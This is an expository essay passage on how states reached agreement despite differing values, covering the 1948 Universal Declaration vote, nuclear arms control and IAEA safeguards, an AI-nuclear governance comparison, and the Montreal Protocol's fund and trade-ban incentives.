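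The result was an incompletely theorized agreement, but it kept some theory. Article 1 still contains a view of what people are like, and it retains the word "born", which Chang tried to delete. The committee left out only the explanation that would have forced some members to reject the text, because no wording about God could have satisfied both Brazil and the Soviet Union.

### Forty-eight votes and eight abstentions

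The minutes of the United Nations' *183rd plenary meeting* (1948) record the votes on the last night. Four of the Soviet proposals in the table were amendments to the text, and the British proposal concerned the colonies.

| Proposal | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet: postpone the Declaration to the next session | 6 | 45 | 3 |
| Soviet: add the rights of nations and national minorities | 8 | 34 | 14 |
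| Soviet: protect the expression of "democratic views" only | 6 | 41 | 9 |
| Soviet: require direct elections | 9 | 36 | 11 |
| Soviet: make national laws the guarantee of every right | 10 | 32 | 14 |
| British: replace the article on colonial territories | 29 | 17 | 10 |
| The Declaration as a whole | 48 | 0 | 8 |

The abstaining states were the Soviet Union, Ukraine and Byelorussia (Soviet republics with their own seats), Czechoslovakia, Poland, Yugoslavia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Honduras and Yemen did not vote. Earlier that evening, seven states had voted against the article on freedom of expression, but none of them voted against the Declaration as a whole.

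Andrei Vyshinsky, who had been the prosecutor at Stalin's show trials, spoke for the Soviet Union. He argued that the text ignored the sovereignty of states and contradicted the UN Charter, which forbids interference in their internal affairs. He also complained that it listed rights without any means of securing them, and that it would let fascists spread propaganda. His complaints about sovereignty and enforcement are consistent if only the state may guarantee rights, whereas an outside guarantee would limit sovereignty even more. Vyshinsky said that rights mean nothing unless the state protects them, and that the state and the individual cannot be in conflict where there are no rival classes.

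Yugoslavia made a better case for the socialist side. Its delegate counted 20 of the 29 articles as political or civil rights and said the text treated a person as an isolated individual. He thought a member of a persecuted minority could not be secure unless the minority itself was protected. This is a disagreement about values, and people in capitalist countries have made the same criticism. But a rule that lets no outsider judge how a state treats its citizens suits any government that wants to hide abuses, so interests explain the Soviet abstention at least as well as socialist doctrine does.

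Saudi Arabia objected to the equality of men and women in marriage and to the right to change one's religion. According to WABE's *Boundlessly Idealistic, Universal Declaration Of Human Rights Is Still Resisted*, it claimed that some of the rights were inconsistent with Islamic law. Other Muslim countries had the same difficulty but responded differently. Egypt's delegate defended limits on whom Muslim women could marry and feared that a right to change religion would encourage Christian missionaries. He then voted for the Declaration and said that Egypt would apply it honestly. The United Nations minutes of the committee's closing debate record that Afghanistan also voted in favour, after reserving the right to bring some articles into line with Muslim principles. Pakistan's foreign minister, Muhammad Zafrullah Khan, argued that Islam itself supports freedom of conscience.

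The votes of these four governments are a poor measure of how much they agreed. Egypt held views about marriage similar to Saudi Arabia's but voted differently, and it voted the same way as Pakistan although the two disagreed about conversion.

South Africa's government had won power in 1948 on a policy of apartheid, the legal separation and ranking of races, and could hardly endorse a text against racial discrimination. It first tried to weaken the text with amendments, in the United Nations' *Union of South Africa* (1948), that would have made people equal only in "fundamental human rights and freedoms", with no mention of dignity, and removed a guarantee of protection against discrimination. The interests of a ruling minority conflicted with those of the people it ruled, although the minority defended apartheid as a view about how races should live.

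### Agreement on rights without agreement on reasons

While the commission was drafting the declaration, UNESCO, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture, asked thinkers what they considered the basis of human rights. *Letters to the Contrary*, Goodale's edited history of this survey, describes how it developed under Jacques Havet and the biologist Julian Huxley, UNESCO's first head, and how it ended in 1948.

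The French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain, who introduced the published replies, gave the project its lasting reputation. In his account, people with fiercely opposed philosophies had agreed on a list of rights, provided that nobody asked them why. He thought they could share practical conclusions while each regarded their own justification as the only true one. He expected disagreement to start when rights had to be ranked, because the ranking would depend on each person's highest value. The same problem arose with Curry and colleagues' seven rules, which were shared but could conflict with one another.

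People came to use Maritain's story as evidence that human rights are universal. The anthropologist Goodale recalls, in the introduction to *Letters to the Contrary* (Stanford University Press), telling a political theorist that anthropological data had not supported universal human rights in 1947 and still did not. The theorist replied by asking about the UNESCO "Philosophers' Committee". The implication was that an anthropologist's doubts would matter less if the wisest people of every culture had been consulted and had agreed.

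In his article *The Myth of Universality* (2018), which rests partly on new archival research, Goodale challenges this account, questioning how global the survey was and whether it influenced the Declaration's drafters. Historians rediscovered the survey only in the late 1990s, when human rights had become more important in law and diplomacy and their defenders needed to answer the charge that these rights were Western. The legal scholar Philip Alston, in an endorsement of Goodale's book, concluded that universal conceptions of human rights come from political compromise and can hardly come from philosophical analysis.

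The criticism weakens the survey more than it weakens Maritain's idea. The delegates who removed "by nature" had a deadline and could see that Brazil's amendment would lose votes, so they did not need a philosopher's advice to stop arguing about God. The minutes of their debates are therefore better evidence than the survey that people can agree on rights without agreeing on reasons. But the minutes cover only 58 governments, and most of the world's cultures had no say in choosing those governments' delegates.

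### The anthropologists' objection

The survey also prompted the best-known rejection of the whole project, the American Anthropological Association's *Statement on Human Rights* (1947). The association's *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights* (2020) explains that Melville Herskovits, an American anthropologist, wrote the 1947 statement in response to the survey. The 1947 statement is relativist about values, but its opening argument does not depend on relativism. It argues that people develop their personalities through their culture, so anyone who respects individuals must also respect the cultures that formed them. It adds that people cannot be free as individuals while the group they identify with is not free. Herskovits feared that a declaration written in Western terms would become another reason to tell colonised peoples that their way of life was inferior.

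The political part of this argument was strong in 1947, when European states still ruled much of Africa and Asia, but the step from respecting individuals to respecting cultures is weaker. A woman may owe her personality to a culture and still want to escape a marriage arranged according to its customs, and then respecting her conflicts with respecting the culture. Another anthropologist, Julian Steward, pointed out in a reply that the caste system in India and racial segregation in the United States were also parts of cultures. Anthropologists who were not prepared to defend these needed some standard besides respect for culture.

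The American Anthropological Association eventually reached a similar view. In a 1999 declaration, it took the Universal Declaration as its "base line" and accepted a duty to protest when any society denies its members or others the chance to realise their humanity. It also wanted to extend human rights to areas that international law did not necessarily cover.

### The peoples who were not there

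Egypt, Ethiopia, Liberia and South Africa were the only African members of the United Nations in 1948. India, Pakistan and Burma had just become independent, but the inhabitants of most colonies had no government of their own to represent them there. In *Rereading the UDHR*, Hoover notes the criticism that the usual account of the Declaration marginalises weaker states and non-Western societies.

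The draft declaration had a separate article applying every right equally to people in "Trust and Non-Self-Governing Territories", the UN's terms for most colonies. Britain, which ruled many of them, proposed replacing it with a general clause against distinctions based on the status of a person's country. The new clause logically covered the same people, but Yugoslavia's delegate objected that colonial peoples lived under such cruel inequality that the text should name them. Seventeen states voted against the British change, but the Assembly accepted it, and people living in colonies lost their separate article without having any part in the vote.

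Universalists can reply that the Declaration was not purely Western. Of the 48 votes in favour, 19 came from Latin America and the Caribbean, 12 from Asia and the Middle East and three from Africa. The other 14 came from Western Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. The actions of former colonies after independence are better evidence, since they were then free to reject the text. In 1960, African and Asian states sponsored a General Assembly declaration to demand an end to colonial rule and require all states to observe the Universal Declaration "faithfully and strictly".

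This later endorsement does not make up for the absence of African and Asian leaders from the drafting. They had good tactical reasons to use a text that their rulers had already signed, and they might have written a different one if they had been present. But their use of the Declaration shows that it could serve people other than the powerful. Hoover prefers to see rights as political claims that people use to contest authority, and on that view who wrote a right matters less than who can use it.

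### "Asian values"

By the early 1990s, the sharpest challenge came from prosperous Asian governments. Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Mahathir Mohamad of Malaysia argued that Asian societies ranked family, social order and economic development above individual liberty, and that Western governments were pressing their own ranking on others. In the spring of 1993, Asian governments met in Bangkok to prepare for a world conference on human rights in Vienna.

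In the United Nations' *Final Declaration of the Regional Meeting for Asia*, usually called the Bangkok Declaration, governments stressed "the universality, objectivity and non-selectivity of all human rights" and said that nothing could justify violating them. They also recognised that, while human rights are universal in nature, states must consider them in the context of a changing process of setting norms, bearing in mind "national and regional particularities and various historical, cultural and religious backgrounds". They affirmed every country's right to determine its own political system.

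In June, 171 states adopted the United Nations' *Vienna Declaration and Programme of Action* (1993) by consensus. It contains the same phrase about particularities and backgrounds, so both sides could quote the words they had wanted, but it reverses the emphasis of the Bangkok text, which conceded universality and made context the main point. Under the Vienna text, states must bear the particularities in mind, but every state has a duty to promote and protect all human rights, whatever its political, economic and cultural system.

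Universalists who reject the "Asian values" argument first question whether its proponents spoke for Asia. Non-governmental groups from the region also met in Bangkok, and their rival text, in the United Nations' *Bangkok NGO Declaration on Human Rights* (1993), defended universal rights against governments that used culture as an excuse. The economist Amartya Sen added that Asia is too varied to have one set of values and that its history includes defenders of tolerance and freedom. The disagreement over obedience within Australia and within Pakistan supports the general point that a prime minister who describes his nation's values may be describing only the values of the people who agree with him.

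Donnelly offers universalists a more modest position. *Neither Relative nor Universal* (2008), a reply to him, summarises it as the view that the concepts of human rights are fairly universal, while particular conceptions of them, and ways of putting them into practice, can vary more. A right to take part in government could then be universal without settling whether a country should have a president or a parliament. This is sensible, but the dispute then becomes where a concept ends and a conception begins. Singapore's government could say that it accepted the concept of free expression and that its restrictions on newspapers were merely its own conception of it.

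### The price of wide assent

The Declaration is soft law, an international text that states commitments without legally binding the states that adopt it. The Assembly's president told delegates on the night of the vote that it was only a first step, with no provision for enforcement. The lack of enforcement made the Declaration easier to support, because a government that disliked one article could vote for the whole text, as Egypt did, without expecting a court to enforce it.

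Vague wording also made agreement easier. Syria's delegate had asked the Third Committee what "brotherhood" in Article 1 meant, and he reported that everyone understood it as the right to live, to be free and to be secure. That is a surprising meaning for the word, but it adds nothing to the rights listed elsewhere in the Declaration, so delegates could keep the word without accepting any new obligation.

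The disagreements returned when states tried to write binding rules. On the night it adopted the Declaration in 1948, the Assembly asked for a draft treaty, which governments took until 1966 to finish. By then they had split it into two treaties, one for civil and political rights and one for economic, social and cultural rights. The United States has ratified only the first and China only the second. Both countries voted for the Declaration, although China's vote came from the Nationalist government, which lost the mainland to the Communists a year later. The division between the treaties is close to the one Yugoslavia made when it counted the articles.

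Even so, no state has been able to ignore the text. The governments that met in Bangkok disputed how to apply human rights, but they did not claim to be free not to apply them. The Vienna conference also recommended a High Commissioner for Human Rights, and within six months the General Assembly agreed to create the post, according to OHCHR, the office that grew out of it. If the drafters had insisted on a shared justification in 1948, they would probably have lost the support of either the religious states or the secular ones, and later campaigners would have had no common text to quote.

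This history supports one version of the diversity claim. Leaving room for several moral traditions made wide agreement possible, and states that disliked particular rights reinterpreted them instead of renouncing the Declaration. The history provides much less evidence about the cooperation claim. Governments seeking to control the atomic bomb in the same years had to try to persuade states to give up a military advantage and let inspectors check that they had. The Declaration's drafters had to do neither, because a government that stops torturing prisoners does not usually fall behind a rival that continues.

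## Nuclear technology: from the Baruch Plan to inspections

The United States was the only country with atomic weapons for four years after it bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. American officials knew that others would catch up but disagreed about when. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had organised wartime science, expected the Soviet Union to need three or four years, according to a 1972 study for the U.S. Congress. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, thought 20 years was more likely. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

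In January 1946 the United Nations created a 12-member Atomic Energy Commission to find a way to confine atomic energy to peaceful uses. Dean Acheson, the second-ranking official in the State Department, led the committee that prepared the American position. David Lilienthal, head of a federal electricity agency, led the committee's board of consultants, which included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer.

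### What international ownership would have required

The consultants first looked for a system of inspection but decided that inspection alone could not work. A reactor that generates electricity also produces plutonium, and much of the work needed for a power station is also needed for a bomb. An inspector who found such a reactor would have to judge what the country's government intended.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Atomic Archive) proposed to avoid the problem by barring every country from the dangerous work. Only an international Atomic Development Authority could mine uranium, produce material for bombs or do research on atomic explosives. A national uranium mine would then be a violation whatever its purpose, so its existence alone would be a "red light".

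Countries could still run research reactors and some power reactors under licence, using "denatured" fuel, which the consultants thought could be contaminated to make it hard to turn into a bomb. According to the congressional study, nobody had shown 25 years later that this worked in practice. The Authority's own plants would be spread around the world, so that no country could gain too much by seizing the ones on its territory. The consultants estimated that a government that seized a plant would need about a year to make enough bombs to be a serious threat. They expected other countries to go to war with conventional weapons before then.

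President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, and Baruch changed it. After mining executives lobbied against international ownership, he proposed that the Authority have "dominion" over uranium, which could leave the mines in national hands. He also added punishments for violators, and in his speech to the commission on 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he said that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto them. Acheson and Lilienthal had both opposed this as unworkable. Under the plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the whole system was operating.

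### Why the Soviet Union refused

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first sign a ban and destroy all their bombs within three months, according to the cable *Australian Delegation United Nations to Department of External Affairs*. They would agree on control afterwards.

Each side proposed an order of steps that put the early risk on the other. Under Gromyko's order, the United States would give up its bombs while the Soviet Union kept its huge army and could build a bomb in secret. Truman wrote to Baruch that America should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm. Under Baruch's order, the Soviet Union would have to stop its own programme and admit inspectors while the Americans still had bombs. The Acheson-Lilienthal report said that the American advantage would disappear over a period of years,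 but also that Americans would be ahead if the system broke down on the way. The commission's majority wanted the commission to decide when each stage was complete, and the Soviet Union could expect to be outvoted there.

Gromyko stated this fear openly in a speech reported in the Wanganui Chronicle's *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed* (1947). He said that the Soviet Union could not count on the goodwill of the majority in the control body and would not let that body decide the fate of its economy. He also rejected unlimited access for inspectors. The Soviet Union would allow periodic inspection of declared plants but offered almost nothing on searches for hidden ones. One historian quoted in the congressional study argues that the regime wanted above all to hide how weak the war had left it.

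The case for ideology as the cause is weaker. Communist doctrine encouraged Soviet leaders to expect hostility from a capitalist majority, and Gromyko mocked international management by comparing it to a company whose members would split the profits by shareholding. But a capitalist mine owner disliked international ownership just as much. Both governments also wanted a veto wherever they expected to need one. The United States had insisted on one when it negotiated the UN Charter because it would not let others order its troops into action.

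Soviet cables published in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* suggest that Moscow could change its position on inspection when it was losing the argument. In October 1946 Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned that his side seemed to oppose any verification. The next month Stalin approved a proposal by his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. But Stalin had already ordered a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb. Four decades later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given it up. If he was right, Baruch might have embarrassed the Soviet Union by being more flexible, but he would not have won its agreement.

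On 31 December 1946, ten members of the commission voted for a report based on the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The General Assembly backed the plan by 40 votes to 6 in the autumn of 1948, weeks before it adopted the Universal Declaration. That support could not make up for the refusal of the Soviet Union, the country most likely to build the next bomb.

### What the rivals agreed on instead

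The superpowers' later agreements required much less of them. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in 1953, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957 with both superpowers as members. The agency helps countries use nuclear technology and checks that they do not use it for weapons. Countries own their reactors and the agency inspects them, which is close to the arrangement that Lilienthal's consultants had rejected. By 1957 the Soviet Union had a hydrogen bomb and no longer had to fear an American monopoly. The inspectors would also be visiting plants in countries other than the two superpowers.

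In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to install a hotline, a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. During the crisis, urgent messages had taken hours to arrive. The hotline required neither side to give up a weapon or believe the other's promises.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty followed in August. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where each could detect the others' tests from a distance. Underground explosions were hard to tell from earthquakes, so the Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would accept no more than three. The three countries so left underground tests out of the treaty and went on conducting them. France and China, which were still developing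 their arsenals, refused to sign.

In August 1967, during the Vietnam War, American and Soviet negotiators submitted identical drafts of a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Both governments wanted to keep bombs away from countries such as West Germany and to avoid a war that an ally might start, even though their ideologies had not moved closer.

### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

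The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. It now has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). The treaty defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, Russia (as the Soviet Union's successor), Britain, France and China. All other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept IAEA inspections. In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and all parties undertake to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

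The treaty's obligations are unequal. Members without nuclear weapons must comply at once and accept inspections, while the five with weapons need only negotiate disarmament, with no deadline and no inspection of their arsenals. India refused to join and has long called the treaty discriminatory. Pakistan and Israel also stayed out.

Most governments accepted these terms for their own reasons. Many did not want a bomb and feared that a neighbour might build one. Others relied on American or Soviet protection, or wanted help with reactors. The treaty is mostly a modus vivendi, and a party can leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests.

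### How inspectors count

A country without nuclear weapons starts by declaring its nuclear material and the design of the plants that hold it. Each plant keeps accounts, much as a bank does. At regular intervals the operator takes stock, and IAEA inspectors compare the books with what they count, weigh and sample. They calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

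Suppose a plant begins the year with 50 kg of plutonium, receives 30 kg and ships out 20 kg. It should have 60 kg left. If inspectors measure 57 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for, and they have to work out whether someone removed it or the measurements were slightly wrong.

The agency judges such gaps against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that could be enough to make a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agency aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity within about a month if the material is nearly ready for a weapon, and within about a year if it is low-enriched uranium, which needs much more processing. The purpose, as Lilienthal's consultants intended, is to warn other countries in time to act.

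Accounting works less well in large plants. If a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements are accurate to 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also seal containers, so they can tell if anyone has opened them, and install cameras to record movements between visits. They cannot use these methods to find a plant that the government never declared. Since 1997 the agency has offered countries an additional protocol that lets inspectors visit more places at short notice and take swabs that can reveal tiny traces of nuclear material.

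A communist and a capitalist can agree that a container holds 57 kg of plutonium while disagreeing about who should own it. Safeguards depend on both accepting the same scales and the same rules for weighing. Agreement becomes harder once inspectors report a problem, because the governments on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency must decide whether a country has broken its obligations. They can refer the case to the Security Council, where any of the five nuclear-weapon states can veto a punishment.

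### Where counting succeeded and where it failed

President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason, since alliances, cost and lack of interest also kept countries from building bombs. South Africa dismantled six bombs, joined the treaty in 1991 and later admitted having built them. Rather than rely on the government's word, the IAEA then compared production records with the remaining uranium to check that none was missing.

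Iraq exposed the limits of checking only what a country declares. It was a party to the treaty and accepted regular inspections, but after the Gulf War of 1991 inspectors discovered a large secret weapons programme. The additional protocol was a response to this failure.

North Korea's case went wrong at a different stage, after inspectors had detected a false declaration. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985. In 1992 it let inspectors in and declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion. The inspectors' samples indicated that it had separated plutonium several times. When the agency asked to examine two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused and threatened to leave the treaty. A deal with the United States froze its known plutonium production from 1994, but the deal collapsed in 2002 after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium.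 North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Other governments had more than ten years to respond to the inspectors' finding, but they could not agree on a measure that would stop North Korea and that they were willing to take.

### The regime in 2026

Parties to the treaty review it about every five years. They last agreed on a final text in 2010. In May 2026 they failed for the third time in a row, although *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) describes the draft as very modest and mostly reaffirming earlier decisions. According to *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026), clashes over the Middle East in 2015 and Ukraine in 2022 hid wider disappointment with weak drafts.

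This time the main dispute was about Iran. In June 2025 the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in later that month. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that delegates at the conference could not agree on a paragraph about Iran's non-compliance that also ruled out its ever having nuclear weapons. Russia, China and Iran then blocked even a procedural text on improving the reviews. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) points to American insistence on the references to Iran, but also criticizes all five nuclear-weapon states as intransigent.

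The treaty and its inspections remain in force without a final text. A more serious danger is that governments compare Iran, which was attacked when it had no bomb, with North Korea, which has bombs and was not attacked. The comparison leaves out much, including that North Korean artillery can reach South Korean cities, but it gives a government that feels threatened a reason to doubt the treaty's bargain.

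The limits on the largest arsenals have also ended. New START, the last treaty capping American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 with no agreed successor, as Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* reports. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and let each inspect the other's bases, though inspections stopped in 2020.

On 19 November 2026, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and did not commit to cutting their arsenals (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply. China has long resisted formal talks, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller than the other two, though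 it agreed with the United States in 2024 that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Gulf News adds that Xi called for the complete prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons. Gromyko took a similar position in 1946. A country that is behind gives up little by supporting abolition, but accepting a limit before it catches up may make its disadvantage permanent.

### Is AI like nuclear technology?

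The comparison with AI became common in 2023, when the OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the most powerful systems would probably need something like an IAEA. This authority would inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. The closest equivalent to plutonium is the specialised chip used to train models. One Taiwanese company makes most of the advanced chips, and it depends on machines from a single Dutch supplier.

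| | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce material | Plutonium and highly enriched uranium | Advanced AI chips |
| Ordinary demand for it | Small and specialised | Large, across much of the economy |
| Usual owner | Governments, or companies under close state control | Private companies |
| Amount needed | Roughly fixed by physics | Falls as methods improve |
| Finished product | Each bomb needs new material | A file that anyone who obtains it can copy |

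Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, defend the part of the analogy that concerns materials. They want governments to track advanced chips and prevent smuggling, as they do with the ingredients of nuclear weapons. This is harder once the chips enter ordinary trade. Renshaw and Hunnicutt mention reports in 2026 that chips from the American company Nvidia were reaching China through Southeast Asia despite American export controls. Governments could count chips, but they have not built a system of accounts and seals like the one used to keep track of plutonium.

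A threshold for AI would also need frequent revision. Suppose one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. In 90 days it performs about 3 × 10²¹, so completing a training run of 10²⁶ operations in that time takes roughly 32,000 chips. If better methods cut the computation needed for the same capability by two-thirds each year, about 3,600 chips would be enough after two years. Inspectors would have to watch ever smaller sites to prevent anyone from developing that capability, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has changed far less since 1945.

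In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) see this as a reason to reject non-proliferation as a model. They argue that knowledge of how to build capable systems is already widespread, so restricting it would require ever harsher controls. They would rather make society resilient to misuse, for example by strengthening defences against cyberattacks. Their objection is strongest for abilities that many developers already have, but weaker at the frontier, where a new model still needs a very large number of chips and a delay of a year or two could give defenders time to prepare.

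Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, take the problem of inspection more seriously than most supporters of the nuclear analogy do. They describe six ways to check large AI projects, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers, and say that some of the technology does not yet exist or needs much more testing. Secrecy is a particular difficulty because someone who examines a training run may see enough to help a competitor, whereas an inspector can weigh plutonium without learning how to design a bomb. Companies would fear inspection as the Soviet Union did, and for commercial reasons as well.

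The choice of what inspectors measure matters even more when countries have different values. Inspectors could check a limit on computing power with meters and records, much as the IAEA checks plutonium, but checking whether a model is "safe" or "fair" would first require someone to decide which answers and risks are acceptable. However, a rule that is easy to measure may miss the danger, since two models trained with equal computing power can behave very differently.

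The order of events is also discouraging for anyone who wants a treaty before AI systems become dangerous. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree while the United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union was still building one. They cooperated after both had large arsenals, and their main agreement was to keep other countries from catching up. An AI treaty on that model could keep new competitors from developing the most advanced systems while the United States and China continued to race each other.

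## The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. India and China at first rejected it as unfair, much as India had rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but both had joined by 1992. Every state has ratified the protocol, which is rare, according to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, a statement from the WMO, the UN's weather agency.

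The ozone layer lies roughly 15 to 30 kilometres above the ground and absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in fridges, spray cans and foam, would drift upwards and release chlorine that breaks down ozone. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, scientists had not yet agreed that CFCs caused this ozone hole. Rich countries at first promised only to halve their use of CFCs by 1999.

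### How the treaty works

The treaty limits what each country produces and what it consumes. It calculates consumption much as a nuclear inspector keeps accounts:

consumption = production + imports − exports

A government can therefore watch a few chemical plants and its customs posts, and doesn't have to count the fridges in people's kitchens.

Three panels of experts report at least every four years on the science, the environmental effects, and the technology and its costs. Only member governments can change the treaty's limits. They can respond to the reports by tightening the limits on any chemical the treaty already covers, and this "adjustment" binds every member without further ratification. If they cannot reach consensus, they need a two-thirds majority that includes most developing countries and most of the others. In 1990 they decided that rich countries would stop using CFCs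 by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996.

Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), CFC substitutes that do not deplete the ozone layer but warm the climate. allAfrica's *Rwanda* reports that 176 of the treaty's 198 parties have ratified the amendment.

Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kg of the controlled chemicals per person got ten extra years to meet the limits. Since 1991, a Multilateral Fund financed by rich countries has paid their "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra expense of switching. If a fridge factory needed $2 million of new equipment to stop using CFCs, but would have spent $500,000 replacing worn-out machines anyway, the fund would pay $1.5 million. Seven developing and seven developed countries sit on the fund's governing committee,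 and a vote passes only with a majority in each group, so neither donors nor recipients can decide alone.

Members may not trade the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty. The ban also covers imports of some products that contain them, such as fridges and car air conditioners. Members can exempt a non-member that proves it is keeping to the limits.

### What India and China wanted

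Rich countries had used most of the world's CFCs, and India and China objected to giving up cheap refrigeration just as more of their people could afford it. Both countries, especially India, also had less to gain from the treaty, because ozone loss is smallest near the equator and dark skin gives some protection against skin cancer. India's environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, argued that the countries that had destroyed the ozone should pay to restore it.

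The ten-year grace period did not resolve this objection, since it only postponed the cost. It also allowed a large increase in emissions. India and China together had about 2 billion people in 1990. If both had used 0.3 kg of CFCs per person each year, their total would have been 600,000 tonnes, more than half of the roughly 1.1 million tonnes the whole world used in 1986.

Other countries could not repair the ozone layer if that happened, which gave India and China bargaining power. The United States at first opposed a new fund but dropped its opposition shortly before the members met in London in June 1990. Donors promised $160 million over three years, and another $80 million if India and China joined. The amended treaty also acknowledged that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on money and technology from rich ones. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

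The donors did not accept a general duty to pay for environmental damage. Under the London text, the fund sets no precedent for other environmental problems, which mattered to American officials who expected similar demands over climate change. The agreement about who owed what was incompletely theorized, since India could regard the money as compensation and the United States could regard it as a sensible purchase.

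### Why staying out stopped paying

A country that gives up CFCs bears the whole cost, but every country shares the benefit. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett uses this problem to explain why the protocol's trade ban mattered.

Suppose ten equal countries can each pay 3 to cut their emissions, and each cut gives every country, including the one that makes it, a benefit of 1. If all ten cut, each gets 10 − 3 = 7, and if none does, each gets 0. But if nine countries cut, the tenth gets 9 by staying out and only 7 by joining. Every country has this same reason to leave the cuts to others, so cooperation may collapse even though all ten prefer 7 to 0.

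Now suppose members refuse to trade with outsiders, and a country that stays out alone loses 3 as a result. Staying out is then worth 9 − 3 = 6, which is less than the 7 it gets by joining, so the country is better off joining. Once every country has joined, none of them bears this loss.

The ban has this effect only when enough countries are members, because an outsider can otherwise trade with the other outsiders. Suppose it loses one third for each country that refuses to trade with it. Its choices are then:

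| Other members | Joins | Stays out, no trade ban | Stays out, with trade ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 9 | 7 | 9 | 6 |

If three other countries have joined, a country does better outside the treaty despite the trade ban. If six have joined, it does equally well either way, and if seven or more have, it does better inside. Members also lose trade with outsiders, and if each broken trade link hurts a member as much as an outsider, a country gains from joining only once eight others have joined. Such a treaty can end up with every country inside or every country outside, and its founders have to recruit enough countries to pass the tipping point.

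The negotiators dealt with this by delaying the treaty's start until at least 11 countries, accounting for two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption, had ratified it. No country would be bound while the treaty was too small to work. The members also had good reason to enforce the trade ban, since production might otherwise move abroad, where producers could undercut the members' own companies.

A payment, like a penalty, can give a country a reason to join. If the nine members each give the tenth country a third of a unit, they cover its full cost of 3, and it gets 10 by joining, compared with 9 if it stays out and there is no trade ban. The nine also benefit, since each gains 1 from the tenth country's cut, more than it pays. The Montreal Protocol used both methods. India and China joined after the fund existed and the ban was in force, so we can't tell from their decisions which mattered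 more.

The United States was not much like Barrett's ten countries, though. American officials estimated in the 1980s that the treaty would cost their country about $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), points out that on the same estimates the country would have gained well over $1 trillion even by acting alone. This is the case in the testing trap where *d* is larger than *g*. Cutting CFCs was worthwhile for the United States, the largest consumer, even without a treaty, and this made the tipping point much easier to reach.

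### Results after nearly forty years

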